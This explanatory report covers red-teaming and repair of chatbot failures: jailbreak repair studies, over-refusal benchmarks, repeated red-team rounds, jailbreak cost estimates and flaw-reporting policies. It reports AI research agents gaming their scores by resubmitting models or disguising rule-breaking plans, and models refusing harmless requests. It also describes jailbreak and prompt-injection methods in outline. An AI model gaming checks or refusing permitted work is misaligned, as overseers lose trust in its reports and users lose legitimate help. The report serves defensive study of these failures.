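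A fix can pass this test and still barely reduce the failure mode. Suppose the filter blocks any message that contains one of 60 words, which the engineers took from the 14 conversations in the testers' log. They rerun each conversation 20 times and get 280 safe answers. Then a tester who hasn't seen the filter writes 100 new questions from the description of the failure mode. In some, the customer misspells the medicine's name, calls it "the white ones", or just asks whether to take "them" before breakfast. The tester asks each question five times, and 17 of the 500 answers are dangerous. That rate, 3.4%, is hardly better than the original 4%.

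To guard against this, the team can divide its test questions before the repair begins, giving half to the engineers and hiding the rest. A hidden question loses its value once the engineers have seen it fail, so the team needs some new hidden questions for each further repair attempt. The pharmacist also needs to provide fresh labels for the judge on the repaired version.

The third check covers legitimate requests. The most useful ones closely resemble the harmful requests, such as a customer asking whether her painkillers have shipped, or which of two parcels contains them. The team compares refusals before and after the fix and also reads some of the answers, because a chatbot can respond without refusing but become too vague to be useful.

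Finally, the team adds the original case to a permanent regression set, along with several variants and any legitimate requests that an early version of the fix broke. It runs the set whenever it changes the product or the supplier changes the model. The pass mark should allow for occasional failures. If the set has 300 cases and each still fails 0.5% of the time, at least one will fail in 78% of runs even when nothing has changed. A rule that any failure blocks a release would soon lead people to ignore the test. It would be better to compare the overall failure rate with the previous version's, and keep the strict rule for a few cases where a failure could kill someone.

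### Fixing an attack from one example

Attackers deliberately reword their messages, so a fix for a jailbreak has to generalise from very few examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well five repair methods do this. They ran six kinds of jailbreak against three models, each behind a filter that checked incoming messages. They then gave each method a few successful attacks of each kind, starting with one.

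Every method began with a step the researchers call proliferation, in which a language model imitates the observed attack many times with different harmful requests. One method then had a language model write text patterns to match the attacks. Another retrained the filter on the imitations and harmless messages.

Given one example of each kind of attack, both methods reduced the success rate of new attacks of those kinds more than fifteenfold. The researchers also tried altered versions of the attacks, such as ones that disguised the request with a different code. Like the pharmacy's list of words, the text patterns lost much of their effect on these versions, far more than the retrained filter did. The retrained filter cut the success rate by 99.6% for the familiar versions and 93.6% for the altered ones. That is a good result, but the altered attacks kept 6.4% of their original success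 rate, about 16 times the share that the familiar ones kept.

About 12% of familiar and altered attacks combined succeeded when the filter was retrained only on the observed examples. Adding 1,000 imitations of each kind to the training data reduced that to about 1.3%.

All five methods increased refusals of harmless messages, and the retrained filter increased them least. However, the researchers took the harmless messages for both training and testing from the WildChat collection. They acknowledge that the filter may partly have learned what WildChat messages look like, so it could raise more false alarms in a product with different traffic.

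Rapid repair helps only after somebody has noticed an attack. Peng and colleagues consider it better suited to harms that build up over many small failures, and say it may be inadequate when a single answer could do great damage. They also warn that attackers who know how the repair works might design attacks that evade it.

### Retraining a filter as attacks change

A filter that works today may miss more attacks next year. Piet and colleagues collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

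They then retrained the detector every week, using its own verdicts on that week's messages as training labels. This could reinforce the detector's mistakes, but when it flagged 0.1% of harmless messages, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4.2% to 0.3%, which was as good as having people label every message. The method needed enough human labels at the start. With one week of them instead of a month, and a looser limit of 0.3% false alarms, the detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% when people kept labelling.

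These results probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers made about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by drawing at random from only 76 templates and combining them with different harmful requests. They used votes on a website where users shared jailbreaks to estimate how often people used each template. Real attacks may be more varied, and the researchers assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector.

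The weekly detector also did badly against two kinds of computer-generated attack that were absent from the data, catching 10% and 14% of the successful ones. To catch unfamiliar attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second system that looks at an attack's effect instead of its wording. When a message produces a harmful reply, the system removes the harmful request, substitutes ten others in turn, and counts how many kinds of harm the model then produces. A universal jailbreak should work for most of the substituted requests. The second system caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks, but it did worse than the weekly detector on the main collection. The researchers suggest using it to alert analysts, who could add new attacks to the detector's training data.

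### The cost in over-refusal

The easiest way to make a chatbot safer is to make it refuse more, but it can then refuse harmless requests too. XSTest, a public benchmark, tests for this with 250 harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 harmful ones. The table shows Microsoft's 2024 results for its Phi-3 models and four others. The last column is the percentage of harmful prompts refused minus the percentage of harmless prompts refused, so a perfect model would score 100 and one that refused at random would score about 0.

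| Model (2024) | Refused harmful prompts | Refused harmless prompts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% | 51.8 |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% | 70.1 |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% | 66.6 |
| Phi-2 | 1.5% | 0.4% | 1.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% | 3.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% | 73.9 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% | 79.1 |

Phi-3-small refused 35 more of the harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium, but also 35 more of the harmless ones. Microsoft describes this as a well-known trade-off between being harmless and being helpful. The trade-off isn't the same for every model, since Llama 3 refused five more of the harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium and 25 fewer of the harmless ones.

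Current models do far better on this test. Jordan (2026) reports in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* that six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts in August 2026. Jordan counted a refusal only when two judges agreed on it, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with Microsoft's. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set of harmless prompts, the same models refused between 15.2% and 45.2%. XSTest has become too easy to reveal most of the remaining over-refusal, and a team that relied on it might wrongly conclude that its fix hadn't increased over-refusal.

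The right fix for over-refusal also depends on which part of the system refuses. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of recent models, and Jordan's results agree for the model's own answers. On OR-Bench-Hard, another hard set, Opus 5 refused 6.2% of the harmless prompts, the lowest rate of the six models. But Anthropic's filter stopped a further 17.4%, which gives Opus 5 the third-highest total. A team that saw only the total might retrain the model when it needed to loosen the filter.

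Counting typical refusal phrases would have confused the results further. GPT-5 mini often opened with such a phrase but then answered, so this method put its refusal rate across all of Jordan's prompts at 32.8%, while the judges found 20.9%. For Opus 5, which refuses in a more conversational style, the method gave 7.0%, compared with the judges' 11.5%.

Models that are more cautious with harmful prompts still tend to refuse more harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.836 between caution and over-refusal, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the models identically. The pattern can also appear between versions of one model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

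Refusing more often sometimes doesn't make a model safer. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, changing only how dangerous the protein's source was. Nineteen models given the same prompts refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of them. Grok 4.20 was best at telling the riskier versions from the harmless ones, though it ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at this than its predecessors, and no better at catching the most dangerous versions.

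Because harmful conversations are rare, even an accurate filter can turn away many more people than it protects. In the pharmacy's forecast, 60 conversations in a million would include dangerous dosing advice in reply to a question about an order. A filter that wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate conversations would turn away about 10,000 customers to protect at most 60. At 0.1%, it would still turn away 1,000. Wrongly blocking customers does less harm if they go straight to a human pharmacist than if they get a refusal.

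Anthropic took a similar approach with Claude Fable 5, launching it with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions because it feared the model could help somebody develop a biological weapon. A weaker model answered the blocked questions instead. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis got answers from the weaker model on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

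Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the repair, which took several weeks. The company rewrote the rules for what the filter should block, asked inside and outside experts for comments, prepared new training data from the rules and retrained the filter. In tests, this cut biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic also checked that the filter still generally caught harmful requests and risky professional research, but the announcement does not report what share it missed, so readers cannot tell whether the change made the filter easier to get past.

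A wide filter can be reasonable when the possible harm is catastrophic and the alternative is to delay the whole product. Anthropic made that choice again for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1, knowing the filter would block some harmless uses. A wide filter would be harder to justify for the pharmacy's false refund promises, which cost little to correct afterwards.

### AI agents that repair known failures

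Much of this work consists of trying a repair, measuring its effect and trying again, so AI agents can do some of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures in small open models. These included deception, compliance with jailbreaks and prompt injections, made-up claims, and sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

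For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score. The agents shared their results and built on each other's methods. They could not copy answers from a stronger model. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

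The scoring made it hard for an agent to do well by fixing only one version of a failure. Each agent tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero overall. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one more benchmark entirely hidden.

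In the paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), the best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for exploiting loopholes in a goal. They closed 82% for deception, 79% for prompt injection and 67% for jailbreaks. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. When agents improved only a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise, which is the same problem the pharmacy had with paraphrases.

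The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Chen and colleagues stress that the contest wasn't equal. The people submitted one idea and couldn't refine it, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it benefited from luck.

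A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases the agent submitted the same model again to try for a higher score by chance. Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, but an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might have got further. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* notes that the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic have all reported agents going to extraordinary lengths to meet an objective.

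In an early test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It could only write training data, and Chen and colleagues rejected any attempt that increased over-refusal or clearly worsened one of the other failures. The best attempt used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. This comparison covers only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, while the full training had many other aims.

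The later title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures. This excludes failures that nobody has discovered, because an agent has no score to improve. Before a tester happened to ask about painkillers while tracking a parcel, agents could have worked on the pharmacy's chatbot for weeks without fixing its most dangerous failure. The limit also excludes failures too rare to show up in a short test and failures that appear only after days of work on a task. An agent can try hundreds of repairs if each attempt takes 30 minutes, but very few if each test takes a week.

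Failures that people find hard to judge are another gap. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could convince people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Chen and colleagues reduce this danger by using fixed tests to decide whether a repair worked. Much of the human work then becomes choosing the tests, and a mistake there would affect every repair the agents make.

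## What repeated rounds achieve and when to stop

Once the pharmacy's fixes have passed their tests, the team can launch the chatbot or hand it back to the testers. Another round would take perhaps ten days, so it helps to know what earlier projects gained by repeating the cycle. Several developers have published figures, but most of these don't show how much of the gain came from the repetition.

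### The Phi-3 cycle

Microsoft describes one such project in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*. Its "break-fix" cycle had five stages, which the company repeated several times:

1. The developers assembled safety training data from public collections and from the red team's findings.
2. They trained the model on this data, mixed with ordinary examples.
3. They ran safety and quality tests on several candidate versions and chose which ones to send on.
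4. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which worked independently of the developers, attacked the chosen versions.
5. The test results and the red team's findings determined what the next round of training should address.

The red team imitated two kinds of adversary. The less skilled one asked directly for harmful content, either in a single message or over a conversation that GPT-4 conducted. The more skilled one used well-known jailbreaks, simple encodings, and conversations that began innocently and escalated. Testers checked the automated scores by hand and corrected any errors.

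Microsoft then ran a set of the red team's prompts on versions of the models from before the cycle and after several rounds. Harmful output fell by 75% on average.

The 75% fall in harmful answers is large, but the comparison doesn't include a version that went through only one round. If harmful answers had fallen from 40% to 12% in the first round and to 10% by the last, the total fall would still be 75%, though the later rounds would have added very little. Microsoft says the cycle dealt with many more risks than a single round of training typically can. This is plausible because a red team can report new weaknesses each time, but the 75% figure isn't evidence for it.

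The test prompts also came from the same red team whose findings had shaped the training data. The pharmacy's word filter passed every rerun of the 14 logged conversations but barely helped with new wordings. Unless Microsoft kept the test prompts away from its developers, some of the 75% could likewise come from training that fitted those particular prompts. Later in 2024, the red team tested a follow-up model, Phi-3.5-MoE, in four languages. It typically resisted common jailbreaks, but role play over several messages still produced violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in all four.

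A developer could measure the value of repetition by training two versions of a system on the same number of examples, one using examples from a single long round and the other using examples from three short rounds. New testers would then attack both versions without knowing which was which. None of the studies below did exactly this, though two came fairly close.

### Earlier studies of repeated rounds

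Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, trained a program to detect offensive messages and had crowdworkers write messages it would miss. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, attacked a filter meant to block any sentence in which a story character gets hurt. Meta put its Llama 2 chat models through repeated human red teaming in 2023. In *MART* (2023), one language model wrote attacks against another, and the researchers updated both after each round.

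| System under attack | Rounds | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of offensive messages (2019) | 3 | Attackers' average score out of 5 | Fell from 4.56 to 1.6 |
| Filter for injuries in stories (2022) | 3 | Time to find a failure, without and with a software aid | Rose from 20 to 44 minutes, and from 13 to 26 |
| Smallest Llama 2 chat model (2023) | Several | Successful attacks per tester per hour | Fell from 1.8 to 0.45 |
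| Chatbot attacked by another model (2023) | 4 | Harmful answers | Fell by 84.7% on an automated score, 53.7% according to people |

As a control, Dinan and colleagues also collected 3,000 offensive messages from people who were not trying to fool a detector. They trained one detector on these and another on the 3,000 messages that had fooled the detector, then tested both on new messages from the attackers. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The detector trained on the control messages scored 41.8 out of 100, and the one trained on three rounds of attacks scored 67.6.

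Attacks were much better training material than the same number of ordinary examples. It is less clear whether three rounds were better than one. The score after the first round was 40.6, but that version had been trained on only a third as many attacks, and the test included messages selected because it had misclassified them. The training also lowered the F1 score on the original test of Wikipedia comments from 83.3 to 78.0.

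Ziegler and colleagues compared the versions more fairly. They randomly assigned each contractor to a version every day, without revealing which one it was, and trained all the versions on the same number of examples. This matters because a tester who takes longer to find a failure may be tired or out of ideas. Meta's figures work out at one successful attack every 33 minutes at first and one every 2 hours 13 minutes later, but tiredness or a lack of ideas could more easily explain that slowdown.

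The contractors needed more time to beat each successive version of the story filter. But each round also introduced a different kind of attack: first from unaided people, then from automatic paraphrasing, then from people using software that suggested words to change. The improvement may have come from this variety as much as from the repetition. Attacks that beat the final version worked nearly as well on earlier ones, so most of the remaining weaknesses were probably old ones that the training had missed rather than side effects of the fixes.

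On ordinary story text, the extra rounds made no measurable difference. Every version missed two or three of 2,447 injuries. The first version may already have been so good that 100,000 test examples were too few to show an improvement. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that rounds against attackers will also protect honest customers.

In *MART*, about 15% of the original problem remained according to the automated score, but about 46% remained according to human judgements. A team that relied on the automated score could easily have stopped too early. *MART* left multi-turn conversations for later work, and *MTSA* (2025) took them up.

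A new form of attack can also undo some of the apparent progress. When Dinan and colleagues let crowdworkers reply within a conversation, the attackers' score rose from 1.6 to 2.89, even though they faced a newer detector that had also been trained on the third round of attacks. Many messages are harmful only in context. At the pharmacy, the reply "Yes, take two more" could be correct or deadly, depending on the question.

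### Repeated attacks on agents

For agents, the most pressing use of repeated rounds is against prompt injection. In December 2025 OpenAI described an automated cycle for the agent in its Atlas browser. An attacker model learns by trial and error to hide instructions that mislead the agent, and engineers use the successful attacks to train a new version and strengthen the safeguards around it. The cycle can run far more often than human testing, but as with any automated search, the attacker model may keep returning to the kinds of attack it has learned.

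OpenAI also used people when it prepared GPT-5. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that two outside groups spent two weeks attacking the links between ChatGPT and services such as email. They reported 47 findings, of which 10 were notable. OpenAI changed some safeguards before release and planned further work on other risks. Separate automated tests attacked the model alone. The outside groups' findings would be more informative if we also knew how many of the 10 attacks still worked after the changes.

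### Time and money needed to find the next failure

After a few rounds, the old attacks mostly fail, and their low success rate is weak evidence of how well new ones would work. A more useful measure is how much effort it takes to find the next failure. If the pharmacy's testers found a dangerous answer every 40 minutes in the first round and every five hours in the third, the chatbot has probably improved, provided that the testers were equally skilled and still trying.

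The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has used this measure on leading models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's red team found a universal jailbreak for the earlier model in about 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public. Finding one for the later model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

Both searches concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that a model's compliance may be a poor guide to risk, since it does not measure whether the answers are accurate or usable by a novice.

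The exact ratio is also uncertain. If each of the two times comes from a single search, and the chance of success is the same every minute, luck alone can make one search many times longer than the other, and a 95% interval for the true ratio would run from about 1.1 to 1,600. The more persuasive evidence is that the public attack was enough for the earlier model, while the later one required hours of expert work.

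Davies reports equally large differences within a single model, which took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The institute has broken every model it has tested, and Davies expects attacks to become more complex as defences improve.

Davies attributes the gains mainly to targeted work, such as separate filters and extra training. In a contest run with Gray Swan, a model's score on a general benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. This suggests that developers can't count on models becoming more resistant just because they become more capable. The result does not show which part of the targeted work helped, or whether repeated red teaming was essential to it.

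*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured effort in dollars. The researchers, from the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, tested four flagship models in July 2026. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and randomly combined them into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red teamer also designed 500 combinations by hand.

Each attack went through three tests in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack had to succeed on at least half of 8 harmful requests, then on half of 24 others, and finally on 75% of the full set of 72. Attacks that passed the last test in at least one field counted as universal jailbreaks.

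| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a great difference. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 1.8% of the random ones. But the expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random attacks. On the two weaker models, the success rates of the two kinds of attack had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the fields, so for these models, at least, a low-effort random search was a good guide to where an expert would succeed.

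The average costs in the table are simply the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker who needs only one jailbreak would pay:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and 2% of candidate attacks are universal, so the attacker tries 50 candidates on average. The attacker first tests each candidate on 8 of 103 requests, then tests only the most promising 10% on the remaining 95. This averages 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate, so the search costs about $44, compared with about $258 if the attacker tested every candidate on all 103 requests.

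The last factor raises the estimate if the successful attacks are variations on one idea. An attacker is less likely to find at least one of ten such variations than at least one of ten unrelated attacks, because an attacker who never thinks of the idea will miss all ten.

This method gives a cost of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the field, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model had a universal jailbreak in biology. The amounts can change a lot depending on the attacker, although the ranking of the models stays the same. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 for cyberattack help from Grok 4.5, while the estimate for a single jailbreak is $206. For chemical weapons help from Gemini 3.1 Pro, skipping the quick first test would raise the cost from $307 to about $3,300.

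Where no attack worked, Timm and colleagues calculated a lower limit using the same reasoning as the 3/n rule for tests without failures. The limit is $14,200 in all 12 such combinations of model and field, including biology on the two weaker models, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can be especially effective against the strongest defences. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although that model had withstood FAR.AI's test. The counts for the weaker models are probably too low. In a sample labelled by people, the automated judges missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the unsuccessful attempts.

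### Estimating the chance of a new type of failure

A team that keeps finding the same few failures may wonder whether any others remain. There is a simple way to estimate this from its log. The chance that the next finding will be of a new type is roughly

number of types seen exactly once / total number of findings.

If testers have 300 findings, and 12 types of failure have appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next finding will be a new type is 12/300, or 4%. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

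If the 300 findings were shuffled, the last one would be new only if it were the sole example of its type. Twelve of the 300 are, so the chance is 4%. The chance that the next finding will be new should be nearly the same, which is why the method works.

The estimate is fairly rough. If another eight types have appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 7.4%. The estimate also applies only to the next finding, so it doesn't show how many types remain. A 4% chance could come from one fairly common type that testers missed or from hundreds of very rare ones.

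It can still help a team decide whether to continue. At 30 findings a day, each with a 4% chance of being a new type, testers would discover about 1.2 new types the next day. If a day of testing costs $4,000, each new type would cost about $3,300. That may be too much to spend on finding another odd reply about parcel sizes, but it is cheap for finding a failure that could kill someone. So the team should repeat the calculation for serious failures alone. If the 300 findings include 20 serious ones, and five serious types have appeared only once, the chance that the next serious finding is of a new type is 25%.

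The method assumes that each finding is an independent draw from the same pool. Red teamers follow up what they find, so their findings are rarely independent. The pharmacy's log had 31 confirmed conversations in four failure modes, and the rarest mode appeared three times. Because no mode appeared exactly once, the estimate would be 0%, which is not credible after only five days of testing.

The team should count separate discoveries instead. Suppose three testers independently found the dosing advice, two found the outdated leaflet, one found the shared accounts, and one found the false refunds. That makes seven discoveries, with two types seen only once, so the estimate becomes 2/7, or about 29%.

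The result also depends on how finely the team divides failures into types. If it treated dosing errors for each medicine as a separate type, many more types would appear only once. The team should settle the categories before calculating. It should also start a new count after a major fix, since findings from the old chatbot no longer apply to the new one.

The method fails when a new kind of attacker appears. Even a very low estimate based on English-speaking testers would have given no information about the failure in Polish. The crowdworkers who attacked Anthropic's early models apparently never tried to obtain harmful code, so no calculation based on their successes could have predicted how the models would respond to such requests. It is better to calculate the chance separately for each group of testers, and to add a new group before concluding that little remains to be found.

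The pharmacy could set its stopping rule before the final round. The rule might require that every known failure that could cause serious injury has a checked fix, and that two new testers, one of them a Polish-speaking pharmacist, find no further type of serious failure in three days. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but if the team chooses them after the round, with the launch date approaching, it will be tempted to choose numbers it has already met.

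### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues use the term "security theater" to criticise how companies and governments present red teaming in public. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but outsiders often see little evidence of this. Of the six exercises the researchers examined, only three had organisers who published specific examples of harmful behaviour. The researchers also point to a conflict of interest. An internal team may never recommend blocking a release, while an outside team willing to recommend it often cannot enforce the recommendation.

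In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on Microsoft's experience to respond to doubts about red teaming. They concede that securing an AI system is never complete. They note that if a model has any chance of producing a certain output, some long enough prompt will draw it out. The practical aim is therefore to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it. They argue that repeated rounds may do this better than a single one, partly because a fix can introduce new risks that only further testing will reveal.

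These positions are largely compatible, because Feffer and colleagues object to treating red teaming as proof of safety, and Bullwinkel and colleagues don't claim that it is. Their main disagreement is about how much red teaming helps, and measuring the cost of an attack is one way to check that.

The recent figures give some support to Microsoft. The institute's search times rose sharply, and Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards in their comparison came from more than a year of repeated work on several layers of defence. But they also found that the cost of breaking a flagship model varied more than a hundredfold between companies. Feffer and colleagues are right on this point, because every major developer claims to do some red teaming, and a customer who knew only that a model had been red teamed would have learned almost nothing about which end of that range it was on.

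Raising the cost of an attack also deters some attackers more than others. An attacker may not spend $1,000 to steal an ordinary customer's prescription record, but might for a celebrity's. Once somebody has paid to find a universal jailbreak, others can copy it for nothing. An attacker who wants general help with a weapon can move to whichever model is easiest to break, so better defences at one company may only redirect the attack.

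The argument about cost does not apply to accidental failures, because a customer who asks about painkillers while tracking a parcel makes no special effort to cause one. For these customers, the pharmacy has to rely on its estimates of how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use.

### Deciding whether to release

The number of hours spent testing a model can be a poor guide to how well it resists attack, as GPT-5 shows. OpenAI reports that more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on the model, or about 12.5 hours each on average. Within a day of its release on 7 August 2025, at least three groups reported jailbreaking it, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. Two of them obtained instructions for an incendiary weapon after three or four messages.

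These reports do not prove that the testing was useless, because nobody knows how many failures the released model would have had without it. Twenty-five of the testers, with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement, tried to get help planning violent attacks from GPT-5's reasoning model and OpenAI's earlier o3, without knowing which was which. They judged the new model safer 65% of the time. OpenAI's outside testers concentrated on that reasoning model, but a faster model answers most questions in ChatGPT, so the public jailbreaks may have affected a version that they tested less. A recipe for one crude weapon is also far less serious than a universal jailbreak for biological weapons.

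But the kind of attack was predictable. Microsoft's red team had tested the model before release and warned that attacks tailored over several messages might occasionally succeed. It thought such attacks required a lot of effort, which is hard to reconcile with one that took three or four messages. OpenAI would have learned more from measuring how long a skilled outsider needed to find the next such failure than from adding up the hours of testing.

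A release decision therefore needs a threshold as well as a list of findings. Feffer and colleagues suggest that organisers state before an exercise what level of risk they would accept and who is responsible for fixes. FAR.AI proposes that flagship models should at least resist widely available attacks that take few resources and that other developers already defend against. Failing would show that a model's developer had left out protections known to be practical, though a model that passed could still be insecure.

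The early exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied never stopped a release. But *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that a leading developer recently delayed a launch until it could deploy stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. A developer that does this still has to decide when the safeguards are strong enough, and the time an expert needs to get past them would be a better guide than the number of rounds completed.

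Launching part of the chatbot would be easier for the pharmacy than delaying the whole launch. If the false refund promises are fixed but some wordings of a question still produce dosing advice, the pharmacy could launch the chatbot for parcels and returns and send every question that mentions a medicine to a pharmacist. The testers could continue with the medical questions while customers use the rest.

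## How outside reports of failures reach developers

Suppose the pharmacy launches its chatbot to handle only parcels and returns, and sends every question that mentions a medicine to a pharmacist. In the second week, a nurse asks whether she can return half a pack because she needs only one tablet a day. She doesn't name the medicine, so the chatbot answers her itself and advises her to take two a day and finish the pack. She sees that this could hurt somebody and wants to report it to someone who can fix it.

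### The path of a report

A report like hers passes through six stages and can stall at any of them.

| Stage | What should happen | How the report can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | The finder learns where to send it | The company publishes no address for such reports |
| Eligibility | The company accepts this kind of failure | Its rules cover stolen data but leave out bad advice |
| Acknowledgement | A person confirms receipt and says when to expect an answer | The finder gets an automated reply and nothing else |
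| Severity grade | Somebody decides how urgent the failure is | The company grades it low, under rules the finder can't see |
| Fix | A named owner repairs the failure and checks the repair | The cause lies in a model that another company supplies |
| Publication | The finder and the company agree what to publish and when | A secrecy agreement forbids publication indefinitely |

The nurse would probably write to the help desk, where somebody who deals with lost parcels might apologise and close the ticket without passing her report to anyone who could change the chatbot.

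Reports also arrive without the details that engineers need. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, and how and in which country the finder accessed it. Of these details, most forms collect only the model's name. Finders wanted short forms. The pharmacy can spare the nurse most of these questions by asking for the time of her conversation and looking up the rest in its logs.

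Longpre says in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* that people keep some flaws secret because they fear a ban or prosecution for breaking a product's terms of use. Security researchers have a partial remedy called a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take action against people who test its products in good faith.

### Which failures vendors accept

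Piao, Li and Woods searched for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors for *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a paper accepted for USENIX Security 2026. They found no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%). They may have missed a few, but they checked at least three places for each vendor, and most people who find a flaw would give up sooner. About 40% of the vendors ran a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports. Another 16% had a formal policy without payment, and the rest gave little more than a contact address.

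Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among companies that supply models, 48% did so, and only 8% had no channel for outside reports. About two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the rest, and a similar share gave a timeline for responses, compared with 31% of the others.

The table shows how often policies accepted or excluded some common kinds of failure.

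| Kind of failure | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up information | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but vendors fairly clearly accept reports of failures that resemble ordinary security holes much more readily than reports of failures in what the model says. If the pharmacy copied the typical policy, it would welcome a report that the chatbot had shown a husband his wife's prescription. It might accept a report about a dangerous dose, and it would probably exclude reports about the false refund promises.

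Vendors gave several reasons for their exclusions. Eight wanted evidence of a real effect on security, and seven considered the behaviour a normal feature of such models. Four thought the risk was low, and two, including OpenAI, pointed out that they could not patch the failure directly. Google added that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is a fair point when a user gets a chatbot to swear at them, but not when the user gets help with a weapon, which could harm other people.

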